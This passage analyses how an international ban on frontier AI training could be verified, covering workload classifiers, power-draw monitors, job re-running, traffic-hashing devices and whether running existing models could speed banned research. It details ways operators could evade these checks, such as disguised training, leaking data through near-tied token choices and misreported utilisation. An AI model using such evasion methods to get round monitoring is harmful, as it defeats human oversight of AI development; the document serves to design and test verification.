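Rahman and Tajdari also tried to evade their own classifier with 20 families of disguise over five rounds, each time testing it on a disguise that was new to it. Its accuracy was lowest, at 43 to 87 percent, against disguises designed with inside knowledge of an earlier version. When the disguised training ran on several chips, the classifier detected at least 99.6 percent of cases. This is encouraging because any large run needs many chips, but these tests used at most eight.

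False alarms would be a burden in a real facility, where nearly all the work should be lawful. Suppose 10 jobs out of 10,000 are banned training. At the rates Rahman and Tajdari measured, the classifier would catch nearly all 10 but also flag about 300 lawful jobs. Inspectors could make it less sensitive or use longer recordings, but they would still need a way to examine the jobs it still flagged.

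The figures also hold only if the readings have not been falsified, and the readings pass through software the operator controls. Rahman and Tajdari say a working system would need secure hardware to protect the readings. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explores an alternative, which is to give a chip test calculations and time its replies. A chip that is busy with something else responds more slowly.

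Inspectors could also measure the power directly. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of an H200, a successor to the H100, and took 10 million readings a second. They could tell training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97 percent accuracy from five-second recordings, even for models new to the classifier. Weight updates were especially easy to recognise. Inspectors would need access to the hardware and would probably have to stay on site, which the 2025 draft would already provide for.

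Gargiulo and Kulp tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by between 28 and 69 percent. When they trained the classifier on three of them, it caught the fourth at least 99 percent of the time, with one exception. That disguise mixed ordinary inference with partial-weight training, which adjusts only a small set of weights. Its weight updates are so brief that the classifier caught only 48 to 88 percent of cases. Adding a rule to detect the update itself raised this to at least 98 percent.

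These results come from a single chip. Gargiulo and Kulp also arranged the tests so that every training recording included at least one complete weight update. In a run with 10-second steps, like the one in the DeepSeek-R1 estimate, a five-second recording could easily miss the update. Inspectors would have to record for longer, or continuously.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a harder problem for all these methods, because most of its computation is inference. Developers now routinely use it in post-training, especially to improve models' reasoning. The model writes many answers to problems, for example in mathematics, and a checking program grades them. The training program then adjusts the weights so that answers like the successful ones become more likely. The updated model writes new answers, and the cycle repeats.

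Writing answers takes up most of the time in reinforcement learning. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, cites measurements of about 70 percent, 85 percent and more than 90 percent of each step. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), which documents the training of a Cantonese model with 30 billion weights, reports that writing answers took 770 of the 889 seconds in a typical step. The project's main reinforcement learning stage used 1,697 GPU-hours, compared with a total of 327 for the more conventional kinds of training.

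Developers often split reinforcement learning between two groups of chips. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) describes one group that only generates answers, using software built for fast inference, and another that updates the weights. A chip in the first group receives problems and sends out text, just as it would if it were serving customers. It calculates no gradients and exchanges none with other chips. A classifier that labelled its work as inference would be correct, and an interconnect limit sized for text would let the answers through.

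Inspectors would have a better chance of detecting the chips that update the weights, because these do calculate gradients, which should be visible in their power draw. But these chips may be a small part of the total and could fit inside one pod. Neither group has shown that its classifier works on a reinforcement learning job. Rahman and Tajdari list no reinforcement learning among their training runs, and Gargiulo and Kulp tested only other kinds of training. Sarbakysh and Moskvin left reinforcement learning for future work, and warn that interconnect limits may not be effective against it.

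In reinforcement learning, the new weights also have to get back to the chips that write the answers. A pod that serves customers can keep the same model for weeks, while one used for reinforcement learning needs frequent updates. In one run spread over distant sites, sending 62 gigabytes of weights took 14 minutes on average. Under a limit of 1 megabyte a second, it would take about 17 hours, which would slow the run severely. But Miahi and Belilovsky have found a way to reduce this traffic more than a hundredfold, so a limit that blocks the ordinary method might barely slow one that sends less data. Inspectors would do better to require that all weights pass through their own server, where they would notice a model that kept changing.

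A facility could spend months running an approved model, without changing its weights, to produce text for a training run elsewhere. Its traffic and power draw would look like inference because the chips would be doing nothing else, so inspectors would have to find out what the text was for. Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that most of the cost of training might one day go into running existing models to write high-quality text for new models to learn from. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) likewise warns that the difference between training and inference may stop being a reliable boundary for regulation.

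## Can inspectors confirm that a declared job is the job that ran?

A facility that only runs inference could still be running an unapproved model, or a second job that it hides from inspectors. Inspectors therefore need to check individual jobs as well as classes of work. The 2025 draft agreement names two ways to do this: operators would declare what their chips are running, and the inspectorate would re-run some of the declared jobs to see whether the results agree. The draft doesn't specify the procedure, but other researchers have designed most of the steps and tested some of them on real chips.

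### From declaration to receipt

Suppose a hospital group wants Llama 3.1 405B to summarise 200,000 patient records of 5,000 tokens each, using 128 H100s in an inspected facility. The facility's operator first declares which model and software the job will use, on which chips, and how much computing it should take. Running a model takes about two operations per weight for each token, so this job needs about 8 × 10^20 FLOP. At 40 percent utilisation, the chips would finish in about four and a half hours. The declaration commits the operator to specific claims that inspectors can test, but it doesn't prove those claims by itself.

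The operator then has to record the details in a way that lets inspectors detect any later change. It uses a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters called a hash. Changing one letter in one patient's record would produce a completely different hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the record. The operator keeps the files but gives inspectors the hashes of the weights, the code and the records, which is called a cryptographic commitment. If inspectors later ask for the files, they can hash them again to see whether the operator has swapped anything, but this does not show that the chips ever used those files.

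Traffic logs can help inspectors confirm that the declared job is the one that ran. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that would hash all data entering or leaving a facility and send the hashes to the inspectors. The operator would have to store the data and produce it on request. Because the inspectors would already hold hashes of the job's inputs and outputs, the operator could not make up a more innocent job afterwards.

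Inspectors next choose some of the logged jobs at random. They must choose after the operator has committed to the logged jobs, because an operator who knew the selection in advance could run only those jobs honestly. An operator might also say it has lost the data for a job it doesn't want checked. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest that an agreement could define a refusal to cooperate as a violation in its own right.

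For each chosen job, the operator sends the original data to a separate set of machines, which run the job again. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) recommends isolating these machines from the ones that serve customers, so that the checking hardware can be slow and secure while the service stays fast. Checking an answer also takes less time than writing it, because the checking machines already have the full text and can process all the tokens together instead of generating them one by one. This is often three to five times faster, according to *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025).

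If the outputs match, the inspectorate can issue a signed receipt recording the job's hashes, the date and the result. The receipt shows that the declared model, given the declared records, produces the declared summaries. It does not show that the chips did nothing else that night, or that the job was harmless, since an honestly declared search for a better training method would pass every step.

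A long training run would cost too much to repeat in full, so inspectors could have the operator save copies of the partly trained model at intervals, then re-run a few randomly chosen stretches from one copy to the next. Baker and colleagues list as unsolved the problem of recognising code or data that an operator has designed to fool a partial re-run.

Inspectors could avoid re-running a job altogether if the operator attached a zero-knowledge proof to each result, which would let anyone confirm the calculation without seeing the data behind it. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), checking such a proof takes seconds at most, but most of the computation goes into producing it. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needs about 44 minutes per token for a model with 7 billion weights. The hospital's job has a billion tokens and uses a model nearly 60 times larger.

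### Why the same job can give different answers

Comparing outputs is difficult because identical jobs often give different results. Computers round numbers, and the order of the calculation affects the rounding. If a computer keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

AI chips add up thousands of numbers in parallel, and rounding makes the total depend on the order in which they are added. That order varies with the type of chip, the software version and the batch size, which is the number of requests the chip handles together. The differences are tiny, but they can change the output when a model's two best choices for the next token are almost tied. Everything after that token may then differ too. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment that put the same question to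 one model 1,000 times, with the randomness in its word choice switched off, and got 80 different answers. An operator who had run a different job could therefore blame a mismatch in the output on rounding.

Their own method, DiFR, leaves less room for this excuse. Chatbots usually pick each token partly at random, using numbers that a program generates from a starting value called the seed. If the operator and the inspectors use the same seed, their tokens should differ only because of rounding. With a shared seed, more than 98 percent of tokens matched. Where they differed, DiFR measured how far the operator's token was from the one the trusted machine picked, because a mismatch caused by rounding is normally a near-tie.

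Karvonen and colleagues tested whether DiFR could detect an operator secretly running a version of a model with its weights compressed to 4 bits each. Within 300 tokens, it distinguished this version from the original almost perfectly, at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. Subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. DiFR was less effective when the operator and the inspectors used different types of chip, and for one model it then could not reliably detect a small increase in the randomness setting. An operator who wanted to break the ban would probably make a much larger change, such as running another model, which should be easier to detect.

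False alarms add up when inspectors check a facility for years. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) re-ran honest answers from four models. Only 0.4 to 1.75 percent of tokens differed, but 41 to 87 percent of answers contained at least one mismatch. Because a rule that flagged every answer with a mismatch would be useless, they keep a running score that rises when suspicious mismatches are more common than in honest work. The chance of any false alarm stays below 1 percent however long the monitoring lasts, provided the honest work resembles the work used to calibrate the score.

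The score was tested on a server that smuggled out data through its choice of words. When the server did not have the seed, the score detected the leak every time, after a median of 6 to 14 answers. When the server had the seed, it could restrict its changes to near-ties, and some of the slower leaks went undetected for all 250 answers in the test. The second case is the relevant one for a treaty, because an operator under inspection runs the machines and would know the seed.

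If inspectors could re-run a job exactly, the operator would no longer have this excuse. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that ordinary inference software gives the same result down to the last bit if inspectors know the type of chip, the exact weights, how the operator split the model between chips, the software versions, and the batch size at each step. Only the batch size changes while a job runs, so an operator would have to log one extra number per step.

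Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on ordinary processors and reproduces every rounding step of four types of NVIDIA chip. In one test it predicted 71 million intermediate values without error. Inspectors could therefore check a job without owning the type of chip that ran it. This did not work for some compressed models whose software adds numbers in whatever order they arrive. An agreement could require operators to use other software for these models.

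The rounding can also help expose a hidden job. An operator who slips extra requests into a batch changes the batch size, and a different batch size usually changed the rounding of the declared answers. With inputs longer than about 4,000 tokens, this effect disappeared while the model read its input but became more dependable while the model wrote its answer. So in the hospital's case, inspectors should look at the rounding in the summaries.

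All these results are for inference. In training, some of the software that calculates gradients adds numbers in the order they arrive, which varies between runs, so exact repetition is impossible. Cankaya notes that developers of the largest models already prefer alternatives to this software because they make training more stable. But there is much less evidence that inspectors could reproduce a medium-sized training run, which needs approval under the draft, than that they could reproduce a chatbot's answers.

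### How many jobs to check

Inspectors can re-run a random sample of jobs instead of all of them. If a fraction *f* of jobs are falsely declared and inspectors check *n* at random, the probability of finding at least one false declaration is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. With 1 percent of jobs falsely declared and 300 checks, this is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 percent. The total number of jobs hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample.

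The amount of computing in 1 percent of a month's work depends on the size of the facility. A facility with 100,000 H100s running at 40 percent utilisation for 30 days (about 2.6 million seconds) performs 100,000 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 2.6 × 10^6, or about 10^26 FLOP. One percent of that is about 10^24 FLOP, the strict threshold. The table divides the month's work into pieces of equal size, so each check covers the same amount of computing.

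| Share of the month's work falsely declared | Amount (FLOP) | Checks needed for a 95 percent chance of finding some of it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 10^25 | 29 |
| 1 percent | 10^24, the strict threshold | 299 |
| 0.1 percent | 10^23, the ceiling for post-training older models | 2,995 |
| 0.01 percent | 10^22, the monitored threshold | 29,956 |

Re-running even the larger samples looks practical for inference. Cankaya estimates that re-running 3,200 requests a day, of the average length on a large commercial service, would require the computing capacity of about three server processors. Imitating the chips' rounding would multiply this by at least ten. Much longer requests and larger samples could raise the number of processors into the thousands, which is still small compared with a facility's 100,000 AI chips.

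The 95 percent figure assumes that every check on a false job exposes it. If each check exposed a false job only half the time, 300 checks would have about a 78 percent chance of finding one. The formula also treats all jobs alike. Suppose an operator has 10,000 jobs and puts the whole false 1 percent of its computing into one of them. Inspectors who picked 300 jobs from the list would have a 3 percent chance of choosing it. Drawing from equal pieces of computing, as in the table, avoids this problem, but only if the declared size of each job is correct.

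The operator must also have declared every job. Inspectors can detect a false declaration by re-running the listed job, but this does not reveal jobs missing from the list.

### Accounting for the rest of the capacity

Inspectors can look for undeclared jobs through compute accounting, which compares the declared work with everything the chips could have done. At the 100,000-chip facility, an error of 1 percent in a month's accounts would be enough to hide a banned training run. An error of 0.1 percent would be enough if the operator could spread the run over ten months. A facility with 1,000 H100s performs only about 10^24 FLOP in a month, so the same percentage errors would hide a hundred times less computation. Compute accounting therefore has to be most precise at the largest sites.

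Utilisation makes this harder, because inspectors need to know that the other 60 percent of the capacity was unused. One percentage point of utilisation at the large facility equals 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP a month. In the hospital's case, the operator could report that the job took nine hours when it took four and a half. The summaries would still match when inspectors re-ran them, but the chips would have been free for the other four and a half hours. Baker and colleagues therefore list as a research problem how to estimate the best utilisation a given job could reach on given hardware.

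*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested electricity use as an independent measure of computation on NVIDIA A100s and found that it works poorly. Every operation uses some energy, but the amount varied about 25-fold, depending on the number format and the data. An operator can run the declared job on data that needs little energy, then use the energy saved for hidden work.

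Kimpson and colleagues disguised hidden work equal to 41 percent of a chip's full capacity, even when the number format of the declared job was known. Their upper limit for any disguise was 116 percent, which exceeds 100 because hidden work in 8-bit numbers can run twice as fast as declared work in 16-bit numbers. The limit fell to 5.9 percent if inspectors could also re-run the declared job at a known clock speed, and if the hidden work consisted of realistic model calculations on a chip that was already warm. But inspectors have no ready way to confirm the clock speed. Kimpson and colleagues give no limit for a whole facility. If the 5.9 percent limit applied to 100,000 H100s, hidden work could reach about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP a month, fifteen times the strict threshold.

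Power readings are more useful for detecting that a chip is doing something other than its declared job. The classifiers described earlier learned from examples of training, but the monitor in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) needs no examples of cheating. It records the current that a chip draws during its permitted work, then flags anything that looks different. On one H200 running a small model, it flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second recordings that contained hidden training. When the chip alternated between declared inference and training, the monitor caught all 188 episodes of training, typically within three seconds.

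The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. A single alarm gives only a rough estimate of the true rate, but at one per 8.8 hours, 100,000 chips would set off more than 11,000 alarms an hour. The method also depends on a calibration recording that contains only the permitted work. Adding about 90 seconds of training to a recording of nearly half an hour stopped the monitor from detecting one kind of hidden training, without causing any unusual alarms. Inspectors would need to control the software while they made these recordings.

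A meter on the building's main supply could be another check. The power use of a large training run has a regular rhythm because all the chips finish each step together. In simulations reported in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham used this rhythm to detect at least 96 percent of undisguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The best disguise varied the amount of work in each step. It hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations, but over a full day the meter still detected at least 87 percent of the runs. In small-scale tests, training disguised this way also needed roughly two to four times as much computing to reach the same result.

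### Watching the cables or trusting the chips

The device that would hash a facility's traffic has to satisfy both the operator, who fears that inspectors will use it to steal models or customers' data, and the inspectors, who fear that the operator will tamper with it. Cankaya and colleagues propose a Secure Gateway Device, which uses passive splitters, pieces of optical fibre that divide a beam of light, to give each side a copy of what the other's equipment sends. The operator can then check that only hashes reach the inspectors, and the inspectors can check that the hashes are correct, without either side having to trust a processor supplied by the other.

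The device would also remove some ways of hiding messages in the traffic. It would overwrite unused fields in the data packets and release the packets on a fixed schedule, so that the operator could not signal through their timing. For fields that need random numbers, each side would commit to a number before seeing the other's, and the device would combine the two.

The answers themselves could hide more data. Cankaya and colleagues cite an estimate by Rinberg and colleagues that an operator could hide about 0.1 bits in each token without failing a re-run. At that rate, a facility with 200,000 busy chips could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a secretly trained 1-terabyte model in under three days. Exact re-running should prevent most of this leakage. The device would do nothing about a forbidden job whose results stayed inside the building, and inspectors would still have to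 search for hidden cables and radio links. Cankaya and colleagues have not built the device yet, but they expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

In chip attestation, a chip uses a secret key to sign a statement about the software it is running, and inspectors can check the statement from anywhere. Some AI chips already have security features of this kind, because customers want to protect their data from cloud companies. Baker and colleagues think that on-chip features could eventually give the fullest view of what a chip does. But both sides would have to trust the companies that designed and made the chips. China would have to trust statements signed by NVIDIA chips in American data centres, and the United States those signed by Huawei chips in Chinese ones. According to Kimpson and colleagues, no monitoring software can yet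 prove its own integrity in this way.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a second processor beside each AI chip and sealing both in a tamper-proof case. This guarantee processor could read everything that enters or leaves the chip and sign a summary, such as a statement that a model took less than 10^24 FLOP to train, without revealing the exact figure. If someone opened the case, the device would erase its keys and could also destroy the chip. An agreement could require new firmware every three months, and chips that missed an update would stop working.

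| Method | Readiness | What the parties must trust | What inspectors see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure Gateway Device | Published design, no hardware | That no other links leave the building | Hashes of all traffic |
| Chip attestation | Basic versions on sale, but no suitable monitoring software | The chip's designer and manufacturer | Signed statements from the chip |
| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | Concept with unsolved technical problems in 2025 | The case, the open-source processor and its supply chain | Signed summaries |

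The gateway is the best fit for the first years of an agreement because it works with existing chips and requires the least trust. However, it also exposes the most information when inspectors follow up a hash, because the trusted machines then need the patients' records and, for a closed model, the company's weights. Cankaya and colleagues assume a secure checking facility that would process this material without showing it to the inspectors. That facility would be an attractive target for spies, and both sides would have to guard it.

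Some operators will refuse to send their data anywhere. The draft allows more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites such as military data centres. Scher and colleagues expect this to make the agreement easier to accept, but warn that other members may consider it unfair. Inspectors would also have the least direct access to some of the sites that rival governments worry about most.

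### Combining independent checks

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle establish compliance on its own:

- security features built into AI chips
- network taps, which copy the data passing between chips
- sensors outside the chips, such as power meters, combined with re-running
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence agencies

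Combining several checks helps because each one fails for a different reason. A secret weakness in a chip's design could defeat attestation, but it would not change the reading on a power meter. An operator might falsify a job's running time well enough to fool the accountants but still need a dozen engineers to keep quiet about it. If three checks each independently missed a violation half the time, all three would miss it only one time in eight.

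However, the layers are not fully independent, because network taps and external sensors both rely on trusted machines to analyse what they record. An operator who compromised those machines could defeat both. The three layers that rely on people need the least new technology and can reveal data centres that a state never declared, which meters in declared buildings cannot do. But whistleblowing works less well in a country where the staff support the violation or fear the government.

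Baker and colleagues also address an easier task than the one the draft would set. Their layers are meant to oversee projects that use thousands of chips for several months, whereas 1,000 H100s could reach the draft's strict threshold in one month. An inspectorate would have to adapt the same methods to find much smaller violations, and much of the hardware still needs to be built and tested even for finding large ones.

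### Switching off what inspectors cannot verify

If these checks cannot give sufficient assurance, Article VII of the draft requires the operator to switch the chips off, and inspectors or approved equipment must confirm that they stay off. Operators therefore lose computing capacity when doubts about their chips remain, which gives them a reason to keep good logs and to avoid software that inspectors cannot re-run.

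Confirming that a chip is off is much easier than confirming what it is doing, and does not require inspectors to see any code, weights or data. In Kimpson and colleagues' measurements, an idle A100 still drew at least 63 watts, while a disconnected chip draws nothing. A power meter would therefore be precise enough to show whether a chip is off, though it is too imprecise to account for a busy chip's work. Inspectors could unplug the machines, seal the connections and leave a camera running. The chips would remain usable, though, so a state could still break out of the ban quickly.

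The rule could affect a large share of the world's chips at first, because owners who refused on-site inspectors would have to leave their hardware idle until remote monitoring became reliable. Scher and colleagues expect secure on-chip mechanisms to take two to five years to develop. They think engineers could retrofit chips in one to two years once the chips are tracked. Scher and Thiergart are hopeful about the period before that, because physical access to a data centre can often replace technology that does not exist yet.

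The draft does not define sufficient assurance. If it meant that no banned training run could fit into the unexplained computing, inspectors would have to account for more than 99 percent of the 100,000-chip facility's work every month, and nobody has shown that they could. Under a less strict reading, inspectors could also rely on the interconnect limits, which would make it hard to combine small amounts of hidden computing on many chips into one large run. The inspectorate could then let most of the facility operate and switch off only the parts with suspicious gaps.

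The United States and China could each veto an order to switch off their own chips. The rule would therefore constrain them less than the other members, even though their compliance matters most.

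## Could running existing models advance the banned capabilities?

The 2025 draft agreement leaves inference largely unrestricted on the judgement that running the models of August 2025 would do little to bring superintelligence closer. Scher and colleagues warned that this could change if the agreement is delayed. A model able to automate much of AI development could find algorithms efficient enough to make up for the computing power that the ban takes away.

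An agreement signed now would permit the models of late 2026, so the judgement has to hold for them too. There are five ways in which they might help somebody build what the ban forbids:

- doing AI research, from proposing ideas to writing the code that tests them
- writing text for other models to train on
- solving harder problems with the same weights, through more computation per question or better surrounding software
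- designing better chips, or faster code for the chips that exist
- carrying out small, permitted training runs as experiments for larger ones

### The 2025 judgement after a year

The most direct evidence is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. A small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's performance data, training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Growth in training compute did not explain the change, and the team tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

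The estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on the benchmark analysis, and it falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Other assessments were lower. Anthropic said publicly in August 2026 that the speed-up had not yet reached a factor of two, though *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's private estimate was just below two. IFP notes that, as of August, the research group Epoch AI saw no recent acceleration in its own benchmarks. The groups may disagree partly because they could see different models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the released models alone could suggest a single jump followed by the old rate of progress.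 The acceleration is much clearer when unreleased models are included.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for how much AI speeds up AI research. The company crosses it if its models are improving twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to the research, and AI plausibly explains the difference. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more cautious. It finds it plausible that the models of July 2026 had crossed the company's early-warning threshold, and agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the review.

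The 2025 judgement is therefore no longer a safe basis for an agreement. If AI causes most of even a 1.4-fold speed-up, inference already contributes substantially to the development of more capable models. But the company using these models had thousands of employees, huge numbers of chips for experiments and permission to train whatever it liked. A ban would remove that permission and many of the chips, and METR's figures can't show how useful the models would be under those conditions.

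### Models as researchers

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested how well a model can do research when the goal is measurable. They chose ten common faults of AI models, such as deception and telling users what they want to hear, and picked small open models that had these faults. For each fault, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy read earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote the code and trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one H200. A separate program scored the result, and all five copies could see the score before choosing what to try next.

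The best methods reduced all ten faults and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also collected ideas for reducing seven of the faults from 28 experienced researchers. The AI's best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An AI researcher cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers were paid $150. The comparison gave the AI an advantage, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the AI's score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But starting the AI from a human idea did not improve its results, which suggests that it did not need expert guidance on where to start.

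This work made models safer, and a ban would presumably allow it. But the same procedure could serve any goal that a program can score, and many capabilities are easy to score. Chen and colleagues worry that automated alignment work may progress more slowly than capability work, where feedback is easier to get. They also caution that their results may not carry over to open-ended research whose quality is hard to judge.

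There is less evidence about open-ended research. IFP describes a project in which Anthropic's models proposed and tested their own hypotheses on an unsolved problem in AI safety. The models achieved a 97 percent improvement in five to seven days, while two human researchers achieved 23 percent in a similar time. The gap is impressive, but the comparison covers only one problem and two researchers.

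Companies also publish figures on how much code their staff now produce, but these are hard to translate into research progress because research involves more than code. Suppose researchers spend half their time coding and half on other work, such as deciding which experiments to run, and each project needs a fixed amount of both. If AI made coding instant, they could spend all their time on the other work and finish twice as many projects, so code output would at most double. A larger rise would mean that the other work had also become faster, or that some of the extra code was of little use. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, has analysed Anthropic's figure for the second quarter of 2026, though some of his colleagues disagree with the assumptions behind his estimate.

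Staff estimates of productivity are also hard to use. According to Cotra, Anthropic's employees say that internal models now make them about 12 times as productive. But METR (2026) reviewed an earlier staff survey and found that it provided little evidence about the risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions. METR's own research has also shown that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately.

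Automated research would weaken one of the ban's main protections, which is that few people can do this work. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people can. He guesses that if governments made the research a crime, total effort would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, because most people obey the law and investors would leave. But prison sentences don't deter a model, so one person willing to break the law could replace the colleagues who had quit with many copies of a permitted model. Inspectors who interview former AI researchers would then have no colleagues to question about the project.

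### Small training runs as experiments

Researchers usually test new ideas on a small model first. Inspectors would not review a run below the monitored threshold of 10^22 FLOP, even if the draft restricted the research behind it.

Much algorithmic progress has come from small experiments. Scher cites a July 2025 study in which his MIRI colleague Peter Barnett estimated how much computing it took to develop the algorithmic innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half took fewer than 8 H100-equivalents, or around 10^21 FLOP in total. That total is a tenth of the draft's monitoring threshold. The draft would also leave clusters of up to 16 H100s outside inspected facilities, and a cluster of that size could do 10^21 FLOP in about 17 hours. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster this small.

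AI systems doing research can also work at this scale. Thirty minutes on an H200, which is about as fast as an H100, comes to at most 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP. Chen and colleagues' AI researchers tried 1,601 methods. At thirty minutes each, training them all would total about 2.9 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a third of the draft's limit for a single unreported run. A lawful cluster of sixteen chips could do it in about two days. Running Claude Opus 4.8 took additional computing, but that was inference, which the draft does not limit.

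PostTrainBench comes closer to measuring work on capability. It gives an AI system an open-weight model, one GPU and 10 hours to improve the model through post-training. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 9.9 percent in September 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23.2 percent by March 2026. Clark reports in *Import AI 468* that the start-up Intology has since reached 51.6 percent, slightly above the human baseline, using more than 4,000 hours of H100 time. Sixteen H100s would provide 4,000 hours in about ten and a half days. The system repeated work that human developers had already done, on a model with only 1.7 billion weights, so it did not advance the state of the art. But the result shows that an AI system can carry out a whole post-training project on the amount of hardware that a private owner could lawfully keep.

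The draft also does not limit how many small runs anyone may do. A facility with 100,000 H100s performs about 10^26 FLOP in a month, enough for 10,000 runs just below the monitored threshold. Nobody would have to report them. The ban therefore limits the size of each experiment much more than the total number of experiments.

### Writing training data

A model can also help build a stronger one by writing its training text. Only the training counts towards the draft's limits, even though writing the text can take more computation. For example, training a model with 9 billion weights on 180 billion tokens stays just under 10^22 FLOP. Writing all those tokens with a 70-billion-weight model would take about 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP of inference, two and a half times as much as the training. The 100,000-chip facility could write them in about 11 minutes.

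How much this would raise a model's capability is uncertain. In one relevant experiment, Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to correct all ten faults in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet could create training data but could not change the training method. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 examples, whereas published methods for open models have used hundreds of thousands or more. This solution brought the early version to an alignment score of 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training.

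So a weaker model can prepare data that improves a stronger one, and a small amount of data may be enough. But the experiment measured behaviour, and it is usually easier to change how a model behaves than to teach it something new. The winning examples also came from simple templates and public datasets, so they are weak evidence of what would happen if a model wrote billions of words of original text.

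Data can improve a model only when someone trains on it. A company that stays within the limits could use better data to get more out of each permitted training run. It would probably still need a banned run to build a model beyond today's best, unless the data made training vastly more efficient.

### More ability from the same weights

One way to get better results from a model without changing its weights is to use more computation on each question, by letting the model reason for longer or make many attempts. If a model solves a problem 1 percent of the time, the probability that at least one of 300 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 percent. Making many attempts works well for code, proofs and anything else where a program can recognise a correct solution. It is less useful for questions such as which line of research is most promising, because somebody still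 has to pick the good answer out of the 300.

The other way is to improve the software around the model, which gives it tools, keeps notes and divides the work between copies. On the standard version of PostTrainBench, Claude Opus 5 scored 34.1 percent by itself and 44.7 percent with Intology's software, Locus. This gain of 10.6 points is almost as large as the 10.9-point gain from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5, which had new weights. With Locus, Opus 5 also beat Claude Fable 5, which scored 41.8 percent without it. Clark takes this as a sign that people are getting much less AI research out of current models than they could.

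Chen and colleagues found similar effects when they removed parts of their own system. The best method closed 17.1 percent of the gap to perfect behaviour without the forum where the AI researchers shared results, compared with 23.3 percent with it. The figure fell from 29.4 to 20.7 percent without the initial survey of earlier research. They ran each version only once, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

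This route is the hardest for the draft to handle. It needs no training run and no hidden chips, and the software is ordinary code that many companies write for harmless reasons, such as making a better office assistant. The draft's commentary says a research ban should cover advances in the algorithms used for inference. But the article lists training methods, research into other kinds of AI, and chips, and doesn't mention inference, so a company could reasonably argue that a program like Locus is legal.

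No one knows how far such improvements could go. Scher and colleagues saw OpenAI's first reasoning models, which spend more computation on each question, as an early sign that AI progress might come to depend less on large training runs. Neither better software nor longer reasoning has turned an existing model into a superintelligence, and both may have limits that only new weights can overcome. But they could still make a permitted model a better researcher, which would strengthen every other route.

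### Faster code and better chips

In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system in which Gemini models repeatedly rewrite a program and an automatic test selects the best versions. AlphaEvolve made a routine used to train Gemini 23 percent faster, which shortened Gemini's training by 1 percent. It also found a way to simplify a circuit in a future TPU. Models have since improved at this kind of work. According to IFP, Anthropic's models now significantly outperform people given the same amount of time to speed up a model's training code.

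Faster code would give a violator only a limited speedup. If chips spend half their time waiting for data, even perfect code can at most double their speed. Sixteen H100s would then reach the strict threshold of 10^24 FLOP in one year instead of two. Faster code wouldn't change the limit for a lawful run, since the draft counts operations, not hours. The gains from a new algorithm that needs fewer operations have no such ceiling, which is why Scher and colleagues worry more about algorithms.

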